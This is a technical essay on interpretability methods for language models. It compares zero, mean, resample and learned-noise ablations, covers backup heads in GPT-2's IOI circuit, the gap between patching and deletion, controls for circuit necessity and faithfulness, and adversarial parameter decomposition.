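Such a study could start with the 156 components of GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than, using the average KL divergence as the measure of damage throughout. It would need two sets of rankings:

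- **One component at a time.** The researcher scores each component under each of the main ablations and under pure noise with its usual mean and variance. For learned noise, the researcher finds the lowest retention weight that keeps the damage below a fixed limit, such as 0.01 nats.
- **All components together.** The researcher trains all the retention weights jointly, as in IBCircuit, and compares the result with a joint search that replaces components with optimal constants.

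Comparing noise with constants within each set would show the effect of the type of replacement, and comparing the two sets would show the effect of searching jointly. The limit on damage should be chosen carefully, because every component that can be replaced with pure noise without exceeding it gets a retention weight of 0, so the ranking can't separate them. The study should also rank components by the estimated information that gets through, since a head that encodes the same information in many numbers can tolerate more noise than one that encodes it once.

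Each ranking should be repeated on several separate sets of inputs, and the learned ones with several random seeds. We could then compare the overlap between two methods' top tens with the overlap between two runs of one method. Correlations between methods should also be adjusted for each method's reliability. For example, if learned noise had a reliability of 0.8 and optimal ablation 0.9, the highest correlation we could expect between them would be about 0.85, so an observed 0.80 would be close to full agreement.

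If noise and optimal constants agreed when applied to one component at a time but not in the joint searches, the disagreement would probably come from components that can perform the same function, rather than from the replacement itself. A joint search selects which of these components to keep, and the two searches could select different ones.

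## What the scores say when components back each other up

Suppose two components output the same signal, +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the rest, and the network outputs the sign of their sum. The sum is normally +2 or −2, and the network's output is always correct.

### Two copies of one signal

The answer depends on the replacement. If the sum comes out at exactly zero, assume that the network guesses:

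| Replacement | Errors with one copy replaced | Errors with both replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, the mean or the best constant | 0% | 50% |
| Matched Gaussian noise | 16% | 50% |
| Output on a random other input | 25% | 50% |
| Output on an edit that reverses the signal | 50% | 100% |

With noise, the network gives the wrong answer when the random value outweighs the intact copy, which happens 16% of the time. With resampling, the replacement contradicts the intact copy half the time. The network's answer is random in those cases and wrong in half of them, so the overall error rate is 25%.

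The first row shows that the network can do without either copy as long as it has the other. The 16% and the 25% therefore come entirely from spoofing, the false information that a replacement inserts. But the 0% is also easy to misread, because the network uses both copies and fails when both are missing, which no score for a single copy shows.

These differences disappear under some measures. One is the average margin, where the margin is the sum multiplied by the sign of the right answer and is normally 2. Replacing one copy with the mean, noise or another output chosen at random lowers the average margin to 1, because all three replacements average zero whatever the input is. Measured by average logit difference, each copy would therefore get half the credit under all three methods, as long as later layers only add the copies together. Error rates and KL divergence don't average out in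 this way.

### Learned noise spreads over the copies

Now suppose the researcher learns a retention weight λ for each copy, as Bian and colleagues do in IBCircuit. If both weights are 0.5, the two half-strength signals add up to a full one. Each copy also contributes noise with a variance of 0.25, for a total of 0.5. The signal-to-noise ratio (the squared signal divided by the variance of the noise) is 1/0.5 = 2. If one copy stays intact and the other becomes pure noise, the signal is the same but the noise variance is 1, so the ratio is 1.

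The price of information makes the equal split more attractive still:

| λ of the two copies | Average price (nats) | Signal-to-noise ratio | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 8% |
| 1 and 0 | Unlimited | 1 | 16% |
| 0.67 and 0 | 0.89 | 0.4 | 26% |

For any given total of the two weights, an equal split has the least noise and the lowest penalty. The faulty formula in the IBCircuit paper depends only on totals, so it gives 1 and 0 the same penalty as 0.5 and 0.5, but the equal split would still be better because it has less noise. Training should therefore spread importance over the copies.

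Noise injection is better than mean ablation for listing everything the network uses, because mean ablation scores both copies at zero. It is worse for finding the smallest circuit that works, because the two copies' weights end up close together and a cutoff will usually keep both or neither. A component with no copy would need a λ of 0.59 to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio of 2, while each of eight copies would need only 0.33. A signal with many copies can therefore rank below a less important one that has none.

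Part of the spreading comes from the noise itself. If the researcher replaced the second copy with its mean instead of noise, the first copy alone could give the right answer every time.

### Backups that are idle until needed

Some backups do nothing measurable until another component fails. Let a and b be 1 if a component works and 0 if a researcher has deleted it, and compare two networks:

- In the first, the output is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), so either component is enough.
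- In the second, the output is always 1, and both components are irrelevant.

In both networks, deleting one component leaves the output at 1, and the gradients at the normal values are zero. Only deleting both components together distinguishes the networks, because the output then falls to 0 in the first and stays at 1 in the second. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves more generally that a perfectly idle backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network.

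The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is close to this case. In the same study, removing the three main name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

The proposed remedy is to measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact network and once with the name movers removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that uses only the intact network. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for damage and depth, the figure dropped to about 40%, no better than guessing. So the method seems to find backups for the particular heads removed, and not just heads that react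 to any disturbance. To use it, a researcher must already know the main heads.

### Does the network repair itself?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes that some later components already counteract an earlier one in the normal network. Ablating the earlier component removes its signal but also weakens the counteraction, which looks like repair. This is simpler than the explanation these results suggest, in which the network detects damage and activates a backup component.

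The paper states this as a straight line:

later component's contribution = baseline + slope × dose

As before, the dose runs from +1 (the earlier component's normal signal) through 0 to −1 (the opposite signal). The later component is a counterweight if its contribution falls as the dose rises, which gives a negative slope. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 units tested on judging statements true or false had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ fairly well. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

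An idle backup can follow the same straight-line law. With a baseline of 1 and a slope of −1, it contributes 0 at the normal dose of 1, 1 at a dose of 0, and 2 at a dose of −1. A single ablation adds only one data point, so it can't distinguish a straight line from a switch that turns on at some threshold. The two accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to, at least until someone measures several doses.

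If the straight-line relationship holds, the amount of "repair" depends on the replacement. Inserting the opposite signal produces twice as much "repair" as inserting the halfway value, so two studies could correctly report different amounts for the same network. But the evidence for modern models comes from a single task, and the researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth. Other tasks may have different proportions of counterweights, or backups that do switch on.

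### When every patch works and no deletion does

Patching and deletion can disagree even if no component reacts to the loss of another, as in the earlier example of two components where patching either one flipped the decision and deleting either one did not. Khemais proves that the same can happen with any number of components from two upwards. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Each component adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by an amount that depends on the input.
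- A linear function turns the total into a score, and the sign of the score is the decision.
- Deleting one component leaves every other contribution unchanged.

Khemais also assumes that the components use only a few directions in the stream, but the proof doesn't need this.

In the example that proves the theorem, each component contributes −0.5 to the score on the current input and +1 on a matched input with the opposite decision. A constant term makes the total score on the current input −1. Patching one component raises the score to +0.5, which flips the decision, while deleting one raises it only to −0.5.

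Khemais attributes the mismatch to redundancy, since the remaining components still support the original decision. But the same mismatch can occur with a single component, which has no backup, and a constant of −0.5. The score is again −1, patching raises it to +0.5, and deletion raises it only to −0.5. The patch has more effect because it removes the old contribution, which adds 0.5 to the score, and also inserts an opposite one, which adds 1. A researcher who finds that patching changes the decision and deletion doesn't therefore can't conclude that the component has a backup.

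A trained network shows the same mismatch. Khemais trained small transformers to look up values in a short list, with questions in two formats. For one format, the search found only one component whose patch was enough to change the answer, an MLP block in the first layer. Patching this block flipped the answer in 17 of 20 test pairs. Deleting the corresponding directions from its weights still left 57% of the answers correct.

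The third assumption is the least realistic, because deleting a head changes what the MLP block in the same layer receives. Khemais measured the resulting reactions for 39 deletions in five small networks. The theory predicted the network's answers less accurately when the reaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The theorem is better read as a warning about what the two experiments measure than as a description of any particular transformer.

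### What patching one component at a time can miss

The problem with idle backups is a special case of a more general one, which Kadu and colleagues work out for patching. Suppose one component outputs a, normally a₀, and a later component's output follows from it as b = ma + c. Now add this term to the network's score:

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

Patching the first component makes the later one recompute its output as b = ma + c, so the second bracket is zero. If only the later component is patched, the first stays at a₀ and the first bracket is zero. Patching a single component therefore can't reveal the term, however large it is. For the pair of idle backups above, m is 0 and both normal outputs are 1, so the term is (a − 1)(b − 1), which is the difference between the two networks.

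The number of such hidden terms grows quickly with the number of components. With two components, a polynomial of degree three has 10 coefficients, and single patches can determine only 7 independent combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and single patches determine 16 combinations, leaving 71.4% undetermined. These figures assume linear connections between the components. In the idealised case that Kadu and colleagues analyse, no polynomial term is completely hidden when the connection passes through a softmax.

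In real networks the recorded outputs don't fall exactly on a line, so single patches always showed some effect of the hidden term in the 185 runs mentioned earlier. But that effect was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the term's mean squared effect was over ten times larger under joint patching. In 180, joint patching increased the hidden term's effect more than it did for 95% of randomly chosen terms.

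This shows only how visible an interaction would be if the network had one. The direct test on S-inhibition heads and name movers found only small interactions between their outputs. The analysis of the 185 runs was also post hoc, and many of the runs share prompts.

### Does training all the noise weights together solve this?

IBCircuit avoids part of the problem, because training all the weights together puts the network in many joint states that patching one component at a time never produces. If two copies add up, as in the first example, training can reveal that both are useful.

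Backups are harder to detect when later layers use the second copy only if the first is missing. Training can then keep the first copy nearly clean and replace the second with noise while barely changing the output, so the second gets a low λ, just like an irrelevant component. Joint training tries many combinations, but the final λ values reflect only one compromise, in which the backup may never have been needed.

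One λ per component also can't describe how components interact. Two components with weights of 0.5 each might carry the same signal or two different signals that the network needs equally. A researcher would have to disturb the components separately and together to find out which.

A possible extension is to fix the λ of the main components at 0, retrain the remaining weights, and see which rise. This would be the noise version of conditional co-ablation, and the known backup heads in GPT-2 small would be a convenient test. The published comparison with the known IOI heads doesn't show how well backups are recovered, because it scores recovery of the circuit as a whole.

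### Why "necessary" needs a control

Backups can make a component that the network uses look unnecessary. The opposite error is to call a circuit necessary because removing it does damage, when removing almost anything of that size would do the same. The matched random sets that Li and Subramani draw from outside each circuit guard against this:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

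If accuracy is normally 90% and falls to 72% without the random set and to 27% without the circuit, the necessity is (72 − 27)/90, or 50%.

They scored the components on 1,000 examples of each task, took the top 10% for each example, and defined the circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these lists. For five of the six tasks, the circuits were clearly more necessary than the random sets. In the sixth, a Boolean logic task, the same components kept appearing in the lists, but removing them did little more harm than removing random ones.

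Passing this test doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. For each task, Li and Subramani also removed the circuits of the other five tasks and compared the losses in accuracy. With circuits found by EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With relevance patching, which uses a different signal in place of the gradient, the gap was 5.4 points. Much of the damage from removing another task's circuit comes from overlap between the circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, which probably do general work that any task needs.

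Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. But they were inconsistent, since the neurons common to a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the list for any one example.

Comparing against a random control doesn't correct for backups either. If a circuit contains only one of two copies, removing the circuit may cause no errors, in which case its necessity will be zero or even negative.

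### Zeroing the wrong thing

A control can also expose a mistake in the ablation itself. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared two pieces of code meant to zero a head in GPT-2 small. In each layer, a matrix mixes the 64 numbers from each of 12 heads into one output of 768 numbers. Zeroing a head's 64 numbers before the mixing removes that head, but zeroing 64 of the 768 numbers afterwards removes part of every head's contribution. Huang found the second version in existing code.

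The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four words. The two versions of zero ablation shared none of their top five heads, and their scores for all 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057. This difference alone could lead two studies that both use "zero ablation" to disagree completely about which heads matter.

Huang then tested the correct version on examples not used to choose the heads. Removing one of its top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an effect.

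The evidence that these heads are specific to copying was much weaker. Their advantage over random heads shrank when Huang subtracted the damage to an arithmetic task (p = 0.078), and a larger rerun gave p = 0.274. Three of the five heads are in the first layer, where they may well do general work on every input. The same test for specificity succeeded in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, so the result may not carry over to other networks.

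### The same disturbance, shuffled

Random components make a good control for the choice of component, but ablating them disturbs the network in different places and by different amounts. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* keeps the place and size fixed. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which carry information along the image in a running state. Mean ablation changes a block's output by some vector. The control adds the same vector with its numbers shuffled, so the disturbance has the same size and location but is no longer related to what the block computed.

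In the smallest model, mean ablation of a single block lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by an average of 0.34 percentage points, and the shuffled version lowered it by almost the same amount. The 90% confidence interval for the difference, averaged over the 12 blocks, was −0.044 to +0.016 points. Most of the damage apparently came from disturbing the network at that point, regardless of what the block had computed.

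The test can detect an effect of content when there is one. In DeiT-Small and Swin-T, two image models that use only attention, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more than the control, respectively. But ablating a single block also does more damage in those models, around 2 points. Relative to the damage, content affected accuracy in the smallest MambaVision about as much as in Swin-T, and far less than in DeiT-Small.

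Removing whole groups of blocks gave a different picture:

| Blocks removed together | Fall in accuracy (points) | Multiple of the separate effects | Same multiple for the shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six Mamba blocks | 3.9 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| All six attention blocks | 20.6 | 7.0 | 2.5 |

The control in this table uses the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage of the network, so their disturbances still add up as they do in the real ablation. The real ablation does far more damage than this control, so the content of these blocks does matter once the others of their kind are gone. Larger versions of the model showed the same pattern.

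Pairs of blocks showed much less backing up. Of the four pairs that interacted most strongly, only one did clearly more damage when removed than its shuffled control. In this network, a researcher who removed pairs instead of single blocks would still miss most of the backing up.

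## Which method can support a claim that a circuit is faithful?

The 87% score that Wang and colleagues reported for their IOI circuit depends on how they disturbed the rest of the network. In 2024, Miller and colleagues re-tested the circuit with small changes to the procedure, and some of their scores were above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit has a larger logit difference than the full network, and a score below 0% means it gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

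| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cutting connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not significantly when cutting connections |
| Ignoring which token positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Averaging over more sentences to get the mean | Higher |
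| Working out a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Much higher |

Cutting connections is arguably the fairer test, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections. Ablating heads leaves every connection between the circuit's heads in place, including those the circuit omits. The score rose when Miller and colleagues cut the omitted connections too, so on balance these connections presumably make the model less likely to predict the right name.

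The result in the last row depends on how the average is calculated. Suppose the full network's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The average logit difference is 2.25 for the network and 2 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 89%. But if we calculate the percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The percentage can be enormous when the full network barely separates the names in a sentence, and a few reached tens of thousands. A circuit can therefore match the network well on average but badly on many individual sentences.

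Two other published circuits were also sensitive to the procedure. One of them, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Mean-ablating the whole model left its accuracy at about 33%, which is chance. Resampling lowered it to 0%, and the circuit also scored 0%, because the replacement always came from an athlete in a different sport. With athletes drawn at random from all three sports, a third of the replacements would have pointed to the right one. (The circuit's discoverers wanted only to find where the model recalls the sport, so the 0% doesn't refute them.)

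### An edge that belongs to the circuit only under some ablations

These experiments can't show which score is right, because nobody knows the true circuit in a trained network. So Miller and colleagues also used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer.

One such model outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". For the sequence y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The model has an edge running straight from the input to its only working attention head, and the program uses that edge only for the position of each token. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on the replacement:

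- Zero ablation destroys the position information, so the model fails without the edge and the circuit has to include it.
- Resample ablation takes the replacement from another sequence, where the third token is still the third token. The position information survives, the output doesn't change, and the circuit can leave the edge out.

A mean taken separately at each position would also keep the information, while a mean pooled over all positions would destroy it.

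*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* counted the edge as part of the true circuit, but tested three search algorithms that use or approximate resample ablation. None fully recovered the circuit. After Miller and colleagues stopped counting the edge as part of the true circuit and made all three algorithms work on edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

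The same problem could affect any comparison with a circuit found by hand. For example, Wang and colleagues found the IOI heads by patching in activations from edited sentences, so a search that uses noise may find different heads without being wrong.

### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task", so a set of prompts alone doesn't define a best circuit. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next, and mean ablation if they take that decision for granted.

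In an online discussion of the paper, a reader replied that if a question is clear enough, only one ablation is correct. For example, someone who asks how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch needs zero ablation. The researchers agreed and said they had been trying to make the same point. They also accepted a correction that averaging over web text should work about as well as zero ablation for that question.

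The disagreement is therefore small. Both sides accept that researchers must decide what the circuit can take for granted, and that this decision rules out some replacements. But it doesn't settle the choice between mean and resample ablation when both use the same reference inputs. Write f(x, y) for the output when the circuit processes the input x and everything else has activations y from a reference input:

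mean ablation = f(x, average of y)

resample ablation = f(x, y) for one random y

average output = average of f(x, y) over all y

The third line gives the network's average output when only the circuit has information about the input. Averaging the outputs over many resamples approaches this value. Mean ablation takes less compute, but it is guaranteed to give the same result only if f is linear in y.

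A circuit can also score well because the replacement activations were poorly chosen. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a task in which paired prompts about Python code use the same variable name. Patching between them leaves the name intact, so a circuit can score well without any mechanism for copying it. Good scores were easy to get this way, but the circuits were unsatisfying, and the study used mean ablation instead. Causal scrubbing would have been a stricter test, but even part of it was much harder to satisfy.

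Researchers can also measure how much their conclusion depends on the choice of replacement. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effect of the same set of heads under removal and under patching in two directions. It also treats a set's causal effect and its reuse in other settings as separate claims, and doesn't infer from a significant effect that the set is minimal or unique.

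### From noise levels to a circuit

Learned noise doesn't directly test claims about what happens when the rest of the network is removed. A high λ means that a component's signal was useful enough to outweigh the penalty on the information it carried, given the noise levels that training had found for all the other components. If those components are removed, the signal may become useless or much more important.

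When Bian and colleagues keep only the heads with a λ above some threshold, they change the network in three ways:

- A head above the threshold, which may have had a λ of 0.7, gets its full signal back.
- A head below the threshold loses its signal completely.
- In the published tests, activations from corrupted prompts take the place of the noise.

Training never evaluated this network, so the circuit needs a new test. A cutoff at λ = 0.3 could remove a head that was still transmitting useful information during training. If the 64 numbers in a head's activation are independent and Gaussian, about 1.9 nats (2.8 bits) still get through at λ = 0.2, and a yes-or-no message takes only one bit.

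There are good reasons to search for a circuit with noise and then verify it with ablation. The search needs no matched prompts, and because ablation disturbs the network differently, a circuit that scored well only because of some quirk of Gaussian noise is unlikely to pass.

Noise would also be a poor choice for the final test, because independent noise from many components adds up. Suppose the IOI circuit keeps the full logit difference of 3.56, and each of the other 118 heads adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 directly to it. The total noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √118, or about 2.2, so the wrong name gets the higher logit about 5% of the time. If the mean were used instead of noise, this would never happen.

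The objection is that the search and the test may measure different things, as in the Tracr model. If a researcher computes the noise's mean and spread separately at each position, a signal that carries only position has no spread, so the noise reproduces it exactly. If the researcher pools the positions, the noise scrambles the signal. A low score in a later resampling test could then mean either that the search failed or that it solved a different task.

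Ablation also can't correct a bad search, since it tests only the circuit that the search found. The ten heads with the highest λ may not be the best set of ten, because each λ depends on signals that the cutoff removes.

A reasonable compromise would be to use λ to shortlist perhaps 50 of the 144 heads, then search those using the ablation chosen for the final test. The researcher would score the resulting circuit on new prompts and state the claim in terms of that ablation.

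### Good scores from circuits the network doesn't use

Even a circuit that passes an ablation test may not be how the network does the task. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) shows this for small transformers in which most weights are zero. The paper uses a learned mask to find the fewest nodes (single activations) that can do a task when all other nodes are set to zero.

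- The search found about 30 nodes that could do a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.
- Some nodes had a different role in the circuit. One distinguished questions from statements there, but didn't do so in the full network.
- On a simplified IOI task, the search used only sentences with one man and one woman. The right pronoun referred to the first person, but a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Many of the 77 successful runs found a circuit like this, which failed when both people had the same gender. On those sentences, the full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81.

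The study used zeroing because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss. In hindsight, the study suggests that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes. A small circuit can score well partly because rescaling the residual stream amplifies the few signals that remain. Fixing the scale at its normal value made the circuits much larger but didn't always make them generalise better.

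The nonsense task is a useful control because it shows how much a search can achieve when there is no real mechanism to find. Random circuits are easier to beat. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, all 75 circuits outranked the 100 random sets of edges of the same size.

The circuit with the higher faithfulness score also isn't always the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size that the same search method found from different random seeds. In some comparisons, the circuit with the better score behaved worse on new prompts.

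*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a related problem in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The model kept much of its accuracy when the heads outside a comparison set of "near-zero" heads were zeroed, but removing this set did far less damage than removing the circuit. The model may have kept this accuracy because its heads are redundant, or because some of the zeroed heads had been interfering with the answer.

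Even a circuit that matches the network may not be the only one that does. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong circuit non-uniqueness" for when two circuits overlap little but both reproduce the network's performance within the same tolerance. The two copies of one signal are a simple example, since under mean ablation each copy is a faithful circuit by itself and the two share no components.

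### Removing the rest in any combination

The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit at once, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose the circuit omits two heads, one of which adds 3 to the logit difference while the other subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit difference unchanged, so the circuit looks complete, even though removing either head alone would change it by 3. A stricter test requires that removing any combination of the omitted components does not change the output much.

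Cancellation can also make a circuit seem as small as possible when it isn't. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with components that output 0 or 1. Three of them output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit always outputs x₂. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ doesn't. A search that tests one removal at a time would stop at three components, even though the one that outputs x₂ is enough.

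Proofs can also replace sampled tests. The proof must show that the circuit's output stays close to the network's for every set of activations that the rest of the network could produce as the input varies over a continuous range. On four image datasets, circuits found with zero ablation met this requirement in 38% to 58% of cases, and those found with mean ablation in 33% to 63%. A search that checked the requirement at every step produced circuits of about the same size that met it every time. But on one dataset this search took about 90 minutes per circuit instead of a fraction of a second, and the method currently works only on small networks.

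Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a circuit stays faithful whichever other components are added to it. One condition is that combining activations from two different inputs always gives activations the network could produce by itself. Correlated activations generally violate this condition, as the result about mixing activations within a circle shows.

### Training with an adversary

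Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build the demand into training. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. It divides up a network's weights instead of its heads and MLP blocks:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, plus a small remainder. Each piece reads one direction in the activations and writes to one direction.
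2. Train a second network to predict, for every piece at every token, an importance g between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each piece by a mask that can take any value from g to 1. A piece with g = 1 stays whole, while one with g = 0 can be absent, whole or anything in between.
4. Train the pieces and the importances to keep the KL divergence from the normal output low. Some of the masks are random, and an adversary chooses others by gradient ascent to make the divergence as high as possible.
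5. Penalise importance, because otherwise setting g to 1 everywhere would be a perfect solution.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an earlier version of the method, relied on random masks alone.

The importance g is a stronger claim than IBCircuit's λ. If λ is 0.2, the network works when that component keeps 20% of its signal and the others keep their own learned shares. If g is 0.2, the network should work when the piece keeps any share from 20% to 100%, whatever shares the other pieces keep within their own permitted ranges. The adversary searches for the worst combinations because nobody can check them all. Even 30 pieces with g = 0 allow over a billion ways of removing some of them completely.

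Without this requirement, a decomposition could score perfectly and still explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one that has a separate piece for every input and marks only that piece as important. Each piece produces the right output when all the others are removed, so this lookup table passes the usual test. It fails when a few of the "unimportant" pieces are left in.

When applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, VPD used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. With random masks, the model's loss on new text rose only from 2.71 to 2.84, but the original model had already reached 2.84 after about 27% of its training.

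The adversary did far more damage, raising the KL divergence to 0.83 after 20 steps of its search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. The decomposition therefore doesn't fully meet the requirement, because some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces still control the output.

The clearest comparison comes from a single prompt, "The princess lost", after which the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces behind this prediction, once with ordinary masks and once with random and adversarial ones. They then tested both circuits in three ways:

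| Circuit | "her" with importances as masks | "her" with random masks | "her" with adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces, found with ordinary masks | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces, found with random and adversarial masks | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Some of the six pieces carry the information that the princess is female, and others respond to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. Together they also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, so the circuit is missing whatever makes the model less certain. The six pieces are sufficient by themselves, but a researcher can't ignore the rest, because a bad enough choice among the omitted pieces reduces the probability of "her" almost to zero.

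A second example shows that the adversary can find real dependencies, not only contrived failures. After "< u , v", the full model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing a group of attention pieces lowered this to 0.015. With ordinary masks, removing the same group from a circuit of 158 pieces left the probability at about 1.000, so the usual test did not detect the group's importance. With adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021.

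Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a circuit has to survive every possible adversary. Unused parts of a network produce small random effects, and an adversary could combine enough of them to make a good explanation fail. They have no satisfying rule for how much robustness is enough, but suggest that a circuit should withstand the ablations researchers would realistically perform.

Researchers could run a low-compute version of this test on circuits of ordinary heads. They would keep the IOI circuit intact, ablate 1,000 random subsets of the other 118 heads, and report the worst results alongside the average. They could then run a short adversarial search for subsets that give even worse results. They could also run the same test on a circuit found with learned noise.

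### Matching the method to the claim

The table below leaves out learned noise because a high λ is a reason to test a component but doesn't establish any of these claims by itself.

| Claim | Method that can support it | Control it needs | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour needs these components at all | Zero ablation of the components | Random components of the same number and type | Zero may disrupt later layers, and backups can hide the need |
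| The behaviour needs them, given the context | Mean, resample or optimal ablation over the task's inputs | Random components, and a second set of reference inputs | Signals that never vary within the task don't count, and backups can hide the need |
| They carry this particular information | Counterfactual ablation in both directions, or restoration after fixed noise if no matched edit exists | Edits that change the wording or the answer but not the information | The replacement may act through a hidden pathway or insert a false signal |
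| The circuit is sufficient alone | Ablation of everything else, using the connections and token positions that the circuit specifies | Random circuits, a nonsense task and new prompts | Omitted effects may cancel, and the circuit may work differently from the full network |
| The rest is safe to ignore in any combination | Random and adversarial removal of subsets of the rest | Adversaries of increasing strength, tested on new prompts | No search covers every combination, and a strong adversary can exploit meaningless interference |
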